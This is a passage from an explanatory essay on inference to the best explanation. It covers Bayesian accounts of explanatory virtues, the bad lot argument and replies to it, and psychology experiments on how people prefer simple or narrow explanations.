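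In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Douven's later book *The Art of Abduction* questions whether such simulations are about explanation. The hypotheses about the bias are equally simple, broad and familiar, and differ only in how well they fit the tosses, which Bayes' rule already takes into account. The reviewer suspects that the bonus rule is equivalent to following Bayes' rule and drawing conclusions at a threshold lower than 0.9.

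The equivalence can't be exact, because the order of the tosses affects the result under the bonus rule but not under Bayes' rule. The main objection still seems correct. A Bayesian doctor who needs to act quickly can treat a patient at a probability of 0.7 without persuading herself that it is 0.9. Speed alone is also a poor test of a rule. A rule that assigned probability 1, after ten tosses, to whichever bias was closest to the observed frequency would be very fast, but for a fair coin it would be wrong about three times in four.

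### Explanatory virtues as parts of Bayes' rule

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, develop the idea that explanatory virtues emerge from Bayes' rule. They take the logarithm of the posterior, which turns the multiplication of probabilities into addition, and identify the terms with familiar virtues. For a hypothesis H and facts x = (x₁, …, xₙ), their decomposition is

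log p(H | x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | H) + log [p(x | H) / Πᵢ p(xᵢ | H)] + log p(H) − log p(x)

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect comparisons. The others correspond to these virtues:

- **Descriptiveness** is the first term, Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | H). It measures how well the hypothesis predicts each fact separately.
- **Co-explanation** is the second term, log [p(x | H) / Πᵢ p(xᵢ | H)]. It measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the facts together than one would expect from its predictions of each.
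- **Power** is the average descriptiveness we should expect if H is true, E_H[Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | H)]. It doesn't depend on which facts actually occur.
- **Unification** is the average co-explanation we should expect if H is true, E_H[log (p(x | H) / Πᵢ p(xᵢ | H))].
- **Simplicity** has no single formula. It could be the number of causes, the number of adjustable parameters or the length of the statement.

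Power, unification and simplicity belong to the prior, log p(H), because people can judge them before seeing the data. Wojtowicz and DeDeo also allow the prior to include considerations that depend on the context.

Suppose a patient has a fever and a rash. Under one hypothesis, each symptom has a probability of 0.5 and they always occur together. The probability of both is 0.5, so co-explanation is log₂ [0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. (A bit is the unit for logarithms to base 2, and each extra bit doubles the probability.) Under another hypothesis, each symptom has the same probability but they are independent. The probability of both is 0.25, so co-explanation is log₂ [0.25 / 0.25] = 0 bits.

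Both hypotheses score −2 bits on descriptiveness, since each symptom contributes log₂ 0.5 = −1. The hypothesis that links the symptoms is therefore better by one bit. If the two had equal priors, it is now twice as probable as the other.

This gives a fairly precise sense to the idea that a good theory connects facts that would otherwise be coincidences. But co-explanation isn't the same as Thagard's consilience. A theory that makes every fact certain has a co-explanation of log (1 / 1) = 0, however many classes of facts it explains, because under that theory learning one fact can't make another more probable. Its breadth shows up as perfect descriptiveness instead. Both values also depend on how people describe the facts. If doctors recorded "temperature minus oxygenation" as a single quantity, a hypothesis that links temperature to oxygenation could lose co-explanation and gain descriptiveness,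 though the total would stay the same. The total is therefore safer to rely on than either part.

The decomposition partly solves the problem of weights that Thagard left open in 1978. Descriptiveness and co-explanation are both measured in bits, and Bayes' rule gives them equal weight. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists go wrong by giving too much weight to co-explanation and too little to simplicity, since they connect everything through an elaborate web of hidden causes. The values in the prior are less settled. Power and unification can be vices as well as virtues, because the world may be less predictable or less connected than a theory implies. Bayes' rule also doesn't fix how many bits a hypothesis should lose for each extra cause. People can express their explanatory preferences in the prior, but the mathematics doesn't justify those preferences.

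### Whether a broader theory must be less probable

Van Fraassen had another objection, which applies even to people who follow Bayes' rule. A better explanation usually tells us more about the world, and the more a theory claims, the more ways it can be false. For any theory T and further claim X, P(T and X) can't be greater than P(T). Van Fraassen concluded that the features that make a theory informative can't be reasons to believe it. They can be reasons to accept it in his special sense, which includes using it as a working hypothesis without believing it is true.

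The inequality is a theorem, but it applies only where one theory contains the other. Scientists seldom choose between theories related in this way. McCain and Poston point out that Newton replaced Kepler's law that a planet moves faster when it is closer to the sun with a more general theory, rather than adding his own laws to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether. Physicists generally consider Einstein's theory the better explanation, but the two make the same predictions, and it is unclear in what sense Einstein's has more ways of being false.

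McCain and Poston also argue that the objection proves too much, because it would count against every method of forming beliefs that are less than certain, including simple generalisation. Adding any uncertain belief to what one already believes makes the whole set less probable. If that were a reason not to add it, nobody should believe that a card drawn at random will not be the king of hearts.

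They add an example in which explaining more makes a theory more probable. Two rival theories have priors of 0.3 and 0.7. The first gives each of two facts a probability of 0.9, and the second gives each 0.3. If the facts are independent under each theory, observing both raises the probability of the first theory from 0.3 to (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.79.

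This shows that explanatory success can outweigh a low prior, but the theory in the example doesn't make any extra assumptions. The harder case is the physician who can explain most of the symptoms with one disease or all of them with two. Suppose she already knows that a patient has disease A, which explains his fever and cough but not his rash. One in 100 such patients also has disease B. The rash appears in half of those who have B and in one in 1,000 of those who don't. The two explanations compare as follows:

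- A without B: 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099
- A with B: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

Given the rash, the probability that the patient has both diseases is 0.005 / 0.00599, or about 0.83. "A" is still at least as probable as "A and B", as van Fraassen's theorem requires. But "A" doesn't compete with the two-disease explanation, because it leaves open whether the patient also has B. The competing explanation is "A without B", which is just as specific and about a fifth as probable.

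Assuming a second disease lowers the log odds of the two-disease explanation by log₂ (0.99 / 0.01), or about 6.6 bits, and explaining the rash raises them by log₂ (0.5 / 0.001), or about 9.0 bits. If one in 50 patients without B had the rash, explaining it would add only about 4.6 bits, and the physician should prefer the single disease and treat the rash as a coincidence.

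## Whether the best available explanation deserves belief

The physician could give the two-disease explanation a probability of 0.83 because her figures covered every case, both patients with disease B and patients without it. People who compare scientific theories, or explanations of a crime, can usually consider only the ones that somebody has thought of, and the best of those may be false. Whether to believe it depends on how far inference to the best explanation deserves trust in general.

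### The case for relying on it

Harman's view that every justified generalisation rests on explanatory reasoning can also serve as an argument for the method, because if he is right, nobody can reject explanatory reasoning and keep ordinary generalisation. Suppose a shopper tries ten cherries from the top of a crate and all ten are sweet. She may conclude that the whole crate is sweet, unless she suspects that the seller put the best ones on top. Her sample is the same either way, but if she suspects the seller, "they are all sweet" is no longer the best explanation of it.

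The example does show that a generalisation has to beat rivals such as a biased sample. It is less clear that the rivals must be compared as explanations, since a Bayesian could say that ten sweet cherries are also probable if the seller arranged the crate. Van Fraassen, the best-known critic of inference to the best explanation, is willing to give up both that method and induction. *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which he co-wrote, quotes his view that neither is a rational basis for expectations about the future.

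Explanatory reasoning can also support conclusions that generalisation can't. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon taught that scientists should collect data and generalise from them, yet he also held that heat is the motion of parts too small to see. As Dellsén points out, nobody had ever observed hot bodies and their moving parts together, so Bacon had no pattern to generalise from. He must have inferred the motion because it would explain the heat.

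According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some researchers think that even in ordinary conversation, listeners work out what a speaker means by looking for the best explanation of why she said it. Philosophers since Bertrand Russell have also used inference to the best explanation against the sceptic who suggests that we are brains in vats wired to a computer. They argue that this hypothesis explains our experiences less well than the hypothesis of an ordinary world, even though both predict the same experiences.

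All this shows that the method would be hard to give up, but not that it leads to the truth. Van Fraassen makes this distinction in *Scientific Realism and the Empiricist Challenge*, where he introduces a lecture by Ernan McMullin, who thought that a single form of explanatory inference drives science. Van Fraassen wants to separate the description of that inference from the claims people make for it.

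### Boyd's argument from the success of science

The best-known argument that the method does lead to the truth comes from the philosopher Richard Boyd, who developed it in the 1980s:

1. Scientists rely on theories they already accept when they design experiments, assess data and choose between hypotheses.
2. These methods work well, since they keep producing theories that predict accurately.
3. The best explanation of this success is that the accepted theories are at least approximately true.
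4. Scientists mostly arrived at those theories by inference to the best explanation.
5. Therefore, inference to the best explanation is reliable.

The third step resembles the miracle argument, that the success of science would be miraculous if its theories were not roughly true. *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* presents that argument as a special case of inference to the best explanation. Van Fraassen's rival explanation is that scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones still in use are bound to be successful. This accounts well for the past successes of surviving theories, but less easily for their later success with phenomena that played no part in their selection.

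Critics, including Larry Laudan and Arthur Fine, objected that Boyd's argument is circular, because its third step uses the kind of inference it is meant to support. Stathis Psillos replied with a distinction that he credited to Richard Braithwaite. A premise-circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises and proves nothing. A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to reach a conclusion about that same rule, and Boyd's argument is circular only in this sense. Psillos thinks this can be harmless as long as using the rule doesn't guarantee a favourable conclusion about the rule. Boyd's argument meets this condition, because the best explanation of scientists' success might have turned out to be something other than the truth of their theories.

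The Stanford Encyclopedia tests this reply with an imaginary community that always infers the worst explanation. The community's theories fail badly. Its members notice that the reliability of their method would be a terrible explanation of these failures, so they use the method to conclude that it is reliable. Their argument is rule-circular in the same way as Boyd's.

Psillos can exclude this case because he also requires that there be no reason to distrust the rule, and the imaginary community has plenty. But scientists also know of many occasions when the best explanation turned out to be false, and nobody has said how many such failures would be too many. Psillos allows that Boyd's argument may only reassure people who already trust the method, and that is probably the most it can do.

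Other defenders avoid the circularity by pointing to the method's record. Each success, such as the discovery of Neptune, is evidence that the method is reliable, just as each black raven is evidence that all ravens are black. But the record must also include the failures. Leverrier, who had predicted Neptune, later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, closer to the sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist.

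### The bad lot argument

In 1989 van Fraassen gave a more specific reason for doubt. A bad lot is a set of candidate explanations that does not contain the true one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can compare only the explanations they have thought of.
2. The comparison shows at most that H is the best explanation on their list.
3. This makes H likely to be true only if the true explanation is likely to be on the list.
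4. In general, we have no reason to think that it is.
5. Therefore, we can't conclude that H is likely to be true just because it is the best explanation on the list.

The bad lot argument differs from Voltaire's objection, which questioned the link between good explanations and true ones. Ladyman and colleagues note that even if the best of all possible explanations were always true, the bad lot argument would still work, because people might never have thought of that explanation.

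Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the list. Suppose the probability that it contains the true explanation is 0.4. Suppose also that the people doing the ranking are good at it, so that if the truth is on the list, the probability that it comes first is 0.8. The probability that the winner is true is then

P(winner is true) = P(truth is on the list) × P(winner is true | truth is on the list) = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

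The winner has a probability of 0.32, so it is probably false, even though it is four times as probable as all the other explanations on the list together, which share 0.08. People who always ranked the true explanation first when it was on the list would still pick a winner with a probability of only 0.4, because that is the probability that the list includes the true explanation.

Mercury's orbit is a real example. The orbit slowly turns, by about 40 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could account for. Norton describes a survey of the problem that the astronomer Erwin Freundlich published in June 1915. It covered four proposed explanations: one or more unseen planets, a slight flattening of the sun, a force of gravity that weakens a little faster with distance than Newton thought, and a haze of matter around the sun. That November, Einstein explained the extra turning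 with his general theory of relativity, which was not among the four.

Psillos thought that van Fraassen was claiming too much, because he took him to mean that the truth is more likely to be off the list than on it. Ladyman and colleagues answer that van Fraassen said only that our best theory "may well" be the best of a bad lot. He doesn't have to show that the list is bad, because the people who want to believe the winner are the ones who need a reason to think the list is good. This seems right, since someone who has no idea whether the truth is on the list can't fill in the first number in the calculation.

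Van Fraassen also argued, more ambitiously, that any theory is very improbable, because there are probably infinitely many unformulated rivals that would explain the evidence at least as well, and only one of all these theories can be true. Ladyman and colleagues concede that he "overplays his hand", because he never shows that these rivals exist. They claim that the mere possibility of equally good rivals is enough to block the inference, and give an actual example from physics, where Bohm's mechanics makes all the same predictions as elementary quantum mechanics. But a mere possibility is weak grounds for doubt, since it is also possible that we are brains in vats. Ladyman and colleagues also accept that fundamental physics may be unusual in having such rivals.

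### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford looked to history for stronger grounds in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, which describes what he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they had before anyone had thought of the theory that later replaced it, even though that theory also fitted the evidence they had. Today's scientists are probably in the same position.

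General relativity would have fitted the observations available in 1800 as well as Newton's theory of gravity did, because their predictions differ by amounts too small for anyone to have measured then. No astronomer of the time could have rejected general relativity in favour of Newton's theory, because nobody would think of it for another century.

If Stanford is right, the fourth premise of the bad lot argument is too mild, because the past gives us a reason to think that the truth isn't on the list, rather than merely no reason to think that it is. The strength of that reason must vary with the subject. The replaced theories that come to mind concern gravity, light, heat and other fundamental topics in science. A physician choosing between pneumonia and bronchitis has a very different record to draw on. Dellsén treats Stanford's argument as a challenge to scientific realism, roughly the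 view that successful theories are true or nearly so, while the bad lot argument applies to explanations of any kind.

### Attempts to complete the list

Adding "none of the above" to a list of explanations guarantees that the list contains something true, but it doesn't solve the problem of a bad lot, because that entry explains nothing and so would never be chosen as the best. If we learned that neither Einstein's special relativity nor Lorentz's ether theory was true, for example, we still wouldn't know what to expect from any experiment.

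Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* examines Lipton's subtler version in detail. Suppose a woman comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. If she could show that "there was a break-in" is a better explanation than "there was no break-in", she would have evaluated the break-in outright, and it wouldn't matter what other explanations she had failed to think of. But she can't compare the two directly, because "there was no break-in" doesn't explain the broken lock.

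Lipton suggested comparing a hypothesis with its negation by way of a more specific hypothesis. If "there was a break-in at noon" ranks above "there was no break-in", then "there was a break-in" must also rank above it, since a break-in at noon is a break-in. Dellsén replies that this comparison is no easier than the original one, because one side is still "there was no break-in". Lipton's method can also show that a hypothesis is worse than its negation, by finding a rival that ranks above it. But then the rival has to be compared with its own negation.

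Jonah Schupbach argues that a bad list of candidate explanations isn't a flaw in inference to the best explanation. In his view, a good form of inference only has to preserve the quality of what people put into it. Deduction, for example, is still a good form of inference even though false premises can lead to a false conclusion. This may defend the method, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe the best explanation on the list.

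### Background knowledge

Boyd and Psillos give a more substantial reply. They argue that scientists already accept many theories when they think up hypotheses, and that these theories rule out most conceivable explanations and leave a short list that is likely to contain the truth.

Lipton turned this into an argument that van Fraassen's position is unstable. Scientists use their background theories to rank new ones, so they can rank well only if those background theories are mostly true. But scientists chose the background theories through earlier comparisons, so if those theories are mostly true, the earlier lists mostly contained the truth. On this view, one can't combine a ranking skill of 0.8 with a list probability of 0.4, because the skill is evidence that scientists tend to produce good lists.

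Ladyman and colleagues answer that believing the background theories to be true depends on inference to the best explanation, which is what is in question. Psillos had partly anticipated this. He argued that van Fraassen also needs some background knowledge, because van Fraassen thinks scientists can reasonably judge a theory to be empirically adequate, that is, right about everything observable. Psillos's point was that scientists would need background knowledge to know that their list of theories included an adequate one. Ladyman and colleagues reply that assuming the list includes an adequate theory is assuming much less than that it includes the true one. Many theories could be right about everything observable but at most one of them is true, so a list is more likely to contain an adequate theory than the true one. They add that the background theories might also need only to be empirically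 adequate.

Lipton's argument works against a critic who grants that scientists rank theories well, but van Fraassen doesn't have to grant that. Mercury's orbit also shows that background knowledge can make a list of candidate theories worse. In 1915 no background theory had better support than Newton's, and astronomers who relied on it looked for hidden matter, although the error was in the theory.

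The reply is much stronger when the background knowledge has an independent source. The person in the kitchen knows how many people live in the house because she has met them, and she can check whether the front door was locked. Neither depends on how good the snack explanation is, so the reasoning is not circular.

### Best and good enough

Lipton and Alan Musgrave both require more of an explanation than being the best on a list. Lipton says it must also be good enough, and Musgrave says it must be satisfactory. Freundlich's survey illustrates this standard. A planet large enough to disturb Mercury would have been hard to miss, a sun flat enough to do so would have looked flatter than it does, and the altered law of gravity gave the wrong motion for the moon. Freundlich concluded that none of the proposals succeeded, and he did not accept the least bad of them.

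There is no agreed standard for "good enough", and setting one is difficult. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, points out that if the standard is so high that any explanation meeting it deserves belief, comparing that explanation with its rivals is pointless. If the standard is lower, some explanations will meet it without deserving belief.

Davey takes an example of this from Dellsén. By 1819 physicists considered Fresnel's wave theory a better explanation than Newton's particle theory. Since they had accepted Newton's theory, they must have thought Fresnel's good enough too. Yet many prominent physicists remained suspicious of Fresnel's theory for most of the 1820s. According to Dellsén, its success had made them wonder whether some other theory, which nobody had yet conceived, might do as well or better.

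### Davey's reformulation

Davey thinks the bad lot argument defeats only careless statements of the method. In his main example, a man wakes up to a messy kitchen, is angry with one of his two roommates, and immediately concludes that this roommate did it. In his anger he never thinks of the other roommate, who is just as likely to be responsible. His explanation is plausible enough, and it counts as the best he has considered because he considered no others.

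To deal with such cases, Davey widens the list to include every easily available explanation, whether or not the person has thought of it. An explanation is easily available if the person could find it by calming down, asking a friend who knows the subject, or opening a textbook. Under Davey's rule, anyone who justifiably believes that H is the best of all the easily available explanations also justifiably believes H. The angry man doesn't meet this condition.

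The case is harder when people have searched carefully but may still be unable to find the truth. Davey imagines someone looking for Bigfoot in a forest whose wildlife nobody understands. She searches day and night, in winter and summer, and leaves hidden cameras, but doesn't find it. The best explanation seems to be that Bigfoot isn't there, though it could be very good at avoiding her or live in a part she hasn't reached. But she keeps coming across unfamiliar plants and animals, so it seems too early to believe that there is no Bigfoot.

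Davey agrees that it is too early, but argues that it is also too early for her to believe that "Bigfoot isn't there" is the best available explanation. She might soon discover an animal with an extraordinary ability to hide, which would change the ranking. In his view, a justified belief requires some reason to expect that further evidence won't overturn it, whether the belief is about Bigfoot or about which explanation is best.

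This protects the rule but makes its premise much harder to establish. A physicist in the 1820s could no longer call Fresnel's theory the best available explanation merely because it was better than its existing rivals. She would have to expect it to stay ahead of new ones too, which would depend largely on whether she thought there was a better theory still undiscovered. Davey accepts this consequence. He thinks that realists and their opponents could agree about the rule and disagree only about when its premise holds. This makes the dispute clearer, but about as hard to settle as before.

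### Weaker conclusions

Another option is to draw a weaker conclusion. The rule that van Fraassen attacked infers that H is true because H explains the evidence better than its listed rivals. Theo Kuipers proposed a comparative conclusion instead, that H is closer to the truth than those rivals. A bad lot doesn't undermine this inference, since one false theory can be closer to the truth than another.

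Dellsén thinks that explanatory reasoning approximates different kinds of probabilistic reasoning, some more demanding than others. If scientists only want to decide which theory to investigate next, a quick comparison may be enough. This is close to Peirce's idea that an explanation gives "reason to suspect" a hypothesis, and Dellsén thinks a Peircean version of the method elegantly avoids the bad lot objection. If scientists want to be confident that a theory is true, they need a long process of gathering evidence, and they may never become as confident as they want.

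For example, it would be a mistake to believe the winner with a probability of 0.32, but sensible to test it before any other hypothesis on the list. However, the weaker conclusions don't support many of the things that people want to say. Most people who have studied the evidence believe that smoking causes lung cancer, not merely that this is closer to the truth than the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that the early stages of cancer might make people want to smoke.

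### Norton's objection

Norton denies that there is a single rule to attack, defend or repair, which everyone discussed so far has assumed. He argues that if we know only that a hypothesis is the best explanation of the evidence, we can't say whether to infer it, because that depends entirely on the details of the case. He calls this a material theory of induction, because it says that particular background facts, not an inference's general form, justify the inference.

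Norton finds two steps in the scientific cases he has studied. Scientists first show that one hypothesis is better than its rivals, usually by finding fault with the rivals, as in the disputes over phlogiston and light. They then conclude that it is the best of all, which he calls the fragile step. Sometimes background facts rule out any other possibility. More often scientists assume that they have been inventive enough to think of every serious one.

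Norton thinks philosophers have overlooked how hard it is to reject rival explanations because they choose examples like footprints in the snow. Lipton's alternatives to a person on snowshoes were a trained monkey and an environmental artist, which are easy to reject. The burglar who stops for bread and jam is not a much more serious alternative. But rival scientific theories usually have able defenders and some supporting evidence.

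One of Norton's cases is the dispute over cathode rays, the beams that come from the negative terminal of a nearly empty glass tube under high voltage. In the 1890s the German physicist Philipp Lenard held that they were waves in the ether, like light, while J. J. Thomson, in England, held that they were streams of negatively charged particles. Both assumed that the rays had to be one or the other.

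In 1894 Lenard found that cathode rays continue through a space with almost no gas in it. Sound needs matter to travel through and light does not, so he concluded that the rays, like light, must be a process in the ether. He knew that magnets bend the rays just as they would bend a stream of charged particles, but he dismissed this agreement as superficial, partly because changing the gas did not affect the bending.

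Thomson showed in 1897 that both electric and magnetic fields bend cathode rays as they would bend negative charges. The ratio of mass to charge was also the same whatever material the rays came from. To rule out waves, he relied on the fact that light bends when one part of a wave travels faster than another, as it does when light enters glass at an angle. A magnetic field that is the same everywhere cannot make one part of a wave go faster. Thomson wrote that he could "see no escape" from the conclusion that the rays were charged particles.

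In 1927 Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer scattered electrons, the particles in cathode rays, off a nickel crystal and saw the patterns that waves produce. According to quantum mechanics, an electron behaves as a wave that carries charge, and a uniform magnetic field can bend it in a way that Thomson had not considered. Norton concludes that Thomson's inference was as good as any but reached the wrong result because one of its background assumptions was false.

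"Wrong" may be too harsh, since physicists still accept the negative charge and the fixed ratio of mass to charge. Only the further inference that the rays were not waves failed. It depended on the choice between matter and ether, while the charge and the ratio came fairly directly from the measurements.

Norton's account explains well why Thomson's argument looked conclusive and where it went wrong. It doesn't solve the bad lot problem, because background facts that seem to exclude every alternative may not exclude them all. Explanatory criteria can still be useful even if Norton is right, because scientists often don't know in advance which background facts matter, and asking what each hypothesis would have to assume is a good way to find out.

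### When each side would accept the inference

Van Fraassen rejects inference to the best explanation as a rule under any conditions, because he thinks no such rule can oblige people to believe more than their evidence implies. In his view, people can come to believe a good explanation without being irrational, but they are irrational if they make it a policy to believe good explanations.

The others would accept the inference in some cases. Psillos would accept it when well-supported background theories have narrowed the list of candidate explanations, and Lipton when the best candidate is also a good explanation in its own right. Davey would want a reason to expect the best candidate to remain the best as more evidence comes in. Norton would want background facts that rule out every alternative, and he would then say that it is those facts that justify the conclusion.

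How much these differences matter depends on the case. If only three people spent the night in a locked house, the list of suspects is complete, so if one of them has a 0.8 probability of having eaten the snack, assuming the culprit is on the list, that is also the probability without the assumption. Nobody has a comparable list of all possible theories of gravity. Even if physicists rank theories so well that a true one on their list comes first 95 per cent of the time, they would need to be about 95 per cent sure that the list contains a true theory before they could give the top-ranked one a probability of 0.9.

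## How people weigh explanations, including those of AI systems

The chance that a top-ranked explanation is true depends partly on how well people rank explanations. The figures of 0.8 and 95 per cent above were only examples. Psychologists have studied how people rank explanations, usually by inventing diseases and asking which diagnosis best explains a patient's symptoms. Some of these experiments record only which explanations people prefer. Others give participants enough information to work out which explanation is most probable, so they also show whether people prefer that one.

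### The first tests of Thagard's principles

In 1993 the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall tested whether people prefer explanations that assume less and explanations that cover more, as Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence predicts. In one of their stories, a woman has felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. One explanation is that she is pregnant. Another is that she has mononucleosis, has stopped exercising and has a stomach virus. Participants rated pregnancy higher, whether they were asked how good or how probable the explanations were. They also preferred pregnancy to a stomach virus alone, which would explain only the upset stomach.

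Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that participants might have cared only about probability. Suppose mononucleosis, giving up exercise and catching a virus each have a probability of 0.1 and are independent. The probability of all three is then 0.001, so pregnancy would be more probable even at 0.002. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked participants how probable each separate cause was. When Lombrozo multiplied their answers together, the complex explanation came out less probable than the simple one in every story.

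A 1994 experiment tried to separate simplicity from probability by telling participants how probable each explanation was. Most followed the probabilities. But they were 20 computer science graduate students, and each saw the same problem several times with different numbers, so they could easily have guessed what the experiment was about.

### One disease or two

Lombrozo's participants had to diagnose an alien called Treda, who has sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases each cause one of them. In the first experiment, with 48 participants, 96 per cent of those given no information about how common the diseases were chose the single disease. Many of them said that having one disease was more likely than having two, which is a sensible guess if diseases are rare.

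The second experiment tested whether people would give up the simple explanation when it was improbable. Lombrozo told 144 participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, and varied the numbers between eight groups. In the most extreme group, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, 610 had one of the other two diseases, and 620 had the other. If the diseases are independent, the probability of having both common diseases is 610/750 × 620/750, or about 0.67, and the probability of having the single disease is 50/750, or about 0.07. The two-disease explanation is therefore about ten times as probable, but 39 per cent of that group still chose the single disease.

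In a third experiment with 108 participants, Lombrozo replaced the written numbers with slides of individual aliens, some of which had tested positive. The table shows the percentage who chose the single disease in four of the groups. It also shows two percentages we would expect, one if people's choices matched the probabilities and the other if they first multiplied the odds of the single disease by four.

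| Odds of one disease against two | Matching the probabilities | Odds multiplied by four | Written numbers | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94 | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| 9:10 | 47 | 78 | 89 | 59 |
| 1:2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 56 |
| 1:10 | 9 | 29 | 39 | 41 |

Lombrozo estimated the factor of four from the second experiment, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.3 to 6. On this estimate, the two-disease explanation had to be roughly four times as probable as the simple one before half the participants would choose it. The corresponding factor for the slides is only about two. Both figures describe groups, so a result of 67 per cent could mean that everyone leans towards simplicity, or that some people calculate and others ignore the numbers.

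Either way, the preference led many people to the less probable answer. People can reasonably expect one disease rather than two when they know nothing else. But the numbers of sick aliens already include whatever advantage one disease has over two, so anyone who adds a preference for the single disease counts simplicity twice. Douven's bonus for the best explanation has a similar fault.

Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have affected what people remembered. After the slides, Lombrozo asked participants how common each disease was. The true figure for the single disease was just under 7 per cent. In the group with odds of 1:2, those who had chosen the single disease estimated 19 per cent on average, compared with 8 per cent among those who had chosen two diseases. Their estimates for the other two diseases did not differ significantly. Lombrozo concludes that people probably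 inflated the figure because they had committed to the explanation. This is plausible, but participants gave their estimates after choosing, so the experiment can't rule out that a mistaken impression of the numbers came first.

The preference largely disappeared when people no longer had to multiply. In a fourth experiment, with 48 participants and odds of 2:3, Lombrozo told one group how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Only 17 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent at the same odds in the second experiment. When she asked another group for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, 46 per cent still chose the single disease. People seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they can't easily see the probabilities.

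### Which causes people count

The simplicity of an explanation can be measured by counting all its causes or only the unexplained ones. Suppose a man is tired and has lost weight because he sleeps badly and has lost his appetite. Adding depression as the cause of the bad sleep and lost appetite raises the number of causes from two to three, but it reduces the number of unexplained causes from two to one. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, call having fewer causes in total node simplicity and having fewer unexplained causes root simplicity.

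Their first experiment, in 2017, used two kinds of invented disease. In the "diamond" version, Treda's symptoms require two diseases together, and a third disease can cause both. In the "chain" version, one disease causes the symptoms and another can cause that disease. Participants chose between an explanation that included the deeper disease and one in which Treda did not have it. In the diamond, including the deeper disease makes the explanation simpler by root simplicity but more complex by node simplicity. In the chain, both explanations have one unexplained cause.

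Pacer and Lombrozo recruited 68 people online and analysed the answers of the 36 who passed comprehension checks. In the diamond version, 83 per cent included the deeper disease, even though this made the explanation worse by node simplicity. In the chain version, 44 per cent did, close to an even split. Both results fit root simplicity.

Participants might still have assumed that two diseases seldom occur together unless something causes both. Pacer and Lombrozo therefore ran a second experiment in which they first showed people 120 aliens and the diseases each one had. They analysed data from 291 of 575 recruits. In the chain version, people's choices roughly matched the frequencies. In the diamond version, people behaved as though the explanation with the deeper disease had a prior probability of about 0.69. They chose it more often than the frequencies justified only when the frequencies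 did not already favour it.

This result fits ECHO better than it fits Hobbs's simpler count, because people, like ECHO, seem to favour a hypothesis that a deeper one explains. But the second experiment shows that they do so even when the frequencies they are shown count against it, so ECHO's resemblance to human judgement is not evidence that it is right to reward deeper hypotheses.

### Explanations that predict unobserved effects

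Thagard's consilience counts the facts that a theory explains. Explanations often imply unchecked facts as well. In *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010) call the number of these an explanation's latent scope. In one of their problems, the spell Delimenta causes lumps and spots, while the spell Homorula causes lumps, spots and bumps. Daryl has lumps, and nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps. Homorula has the broader latent scope because it predicts one more unobserved symptom.

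If the two spells are equally common and always cause their symptoms, Daryl's lumps give no reason to prefer either. Bayes' rule says that the odds after the evidence are the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods:

P(Delimenta | lumps) / P(Homorula | lumps) = [P(Delimenta) / P(Homorula)] × [P(lumps | Delimenta) / P(lumps | Homorula)] = 1 × 1 = 1

People generally preferred Delimenta, the narrower spell. When 30 participants typed in the most satisfying explanation, 72 per cent of their answers to such problems named the narrower spell, 7 per cent named the broader one and 21 per cent named neither. In another version, Khemlani and colleagues told 26 people that the spells were equally common and always had their effects, and asked which was more likely. They chose the narrower spell 80 per cent of the time. When the patient had a symptom that only the broader spell could cause, they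 almost always chose the broader spell, so they had understood the task.

One worry is that participants took "we don't know whether Daryl has bumps" to mean that he doesn't. Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, thinks that people often have good reason to infer this way. In an example from earlier research, half the members of a tribe are hunters, who carry spears, and half are spear fishermen, who carry spears and nets. You meet a man with a spear and don't know whether he has a net. Suppose you would notice a net four times out of five if he had one. You are then five times as likely to see no net if he is a hunter as if he is a fisherman, so the odds are 5:1 that he is a hunter.

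Stephan ran six experiments with 2,200 participants in total. The preference for the narrower explanation was stronger when the missing feature would have been easy to see. It was also stronger when participants had to choose one explanation and so couldn't give the correct answer, that both were equally probable. When they could give that answer, the preference was weak at best, and only a minority made a genuine mistake in reasoning.

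In reply, Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The latent scope bias*, reviewed 44 studies, including Stephan's and two new ones of their own, and found a preference for narrow explanations in the large majority. In the new studies, 187 people answered in their own words. Narrow explanations made up 55 per cent of the answers when people were asked for the most satisfying explanation and 62 per cent when they were asked for the most likely. About a third of the answers were noncommittal, such as "both" or "we can't be sure".

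So the preference doesn't depend on forcing people to choose. However, participants in the new studies weren't told why some symptoms remained unconfirmed, so they could still have inferred that somebody would have noticed those symptoms if they were present. In one of Stephan's experiments, the preference was statistically significant when participants were given no reason, but not when they were told that someone had spilled coffee on the test results. A 2010 experiment did find the preference among participants who knew that the laboratory was running late, but it had only 25 participants. Some of the preference is probably a real error, but how much is uncertain.

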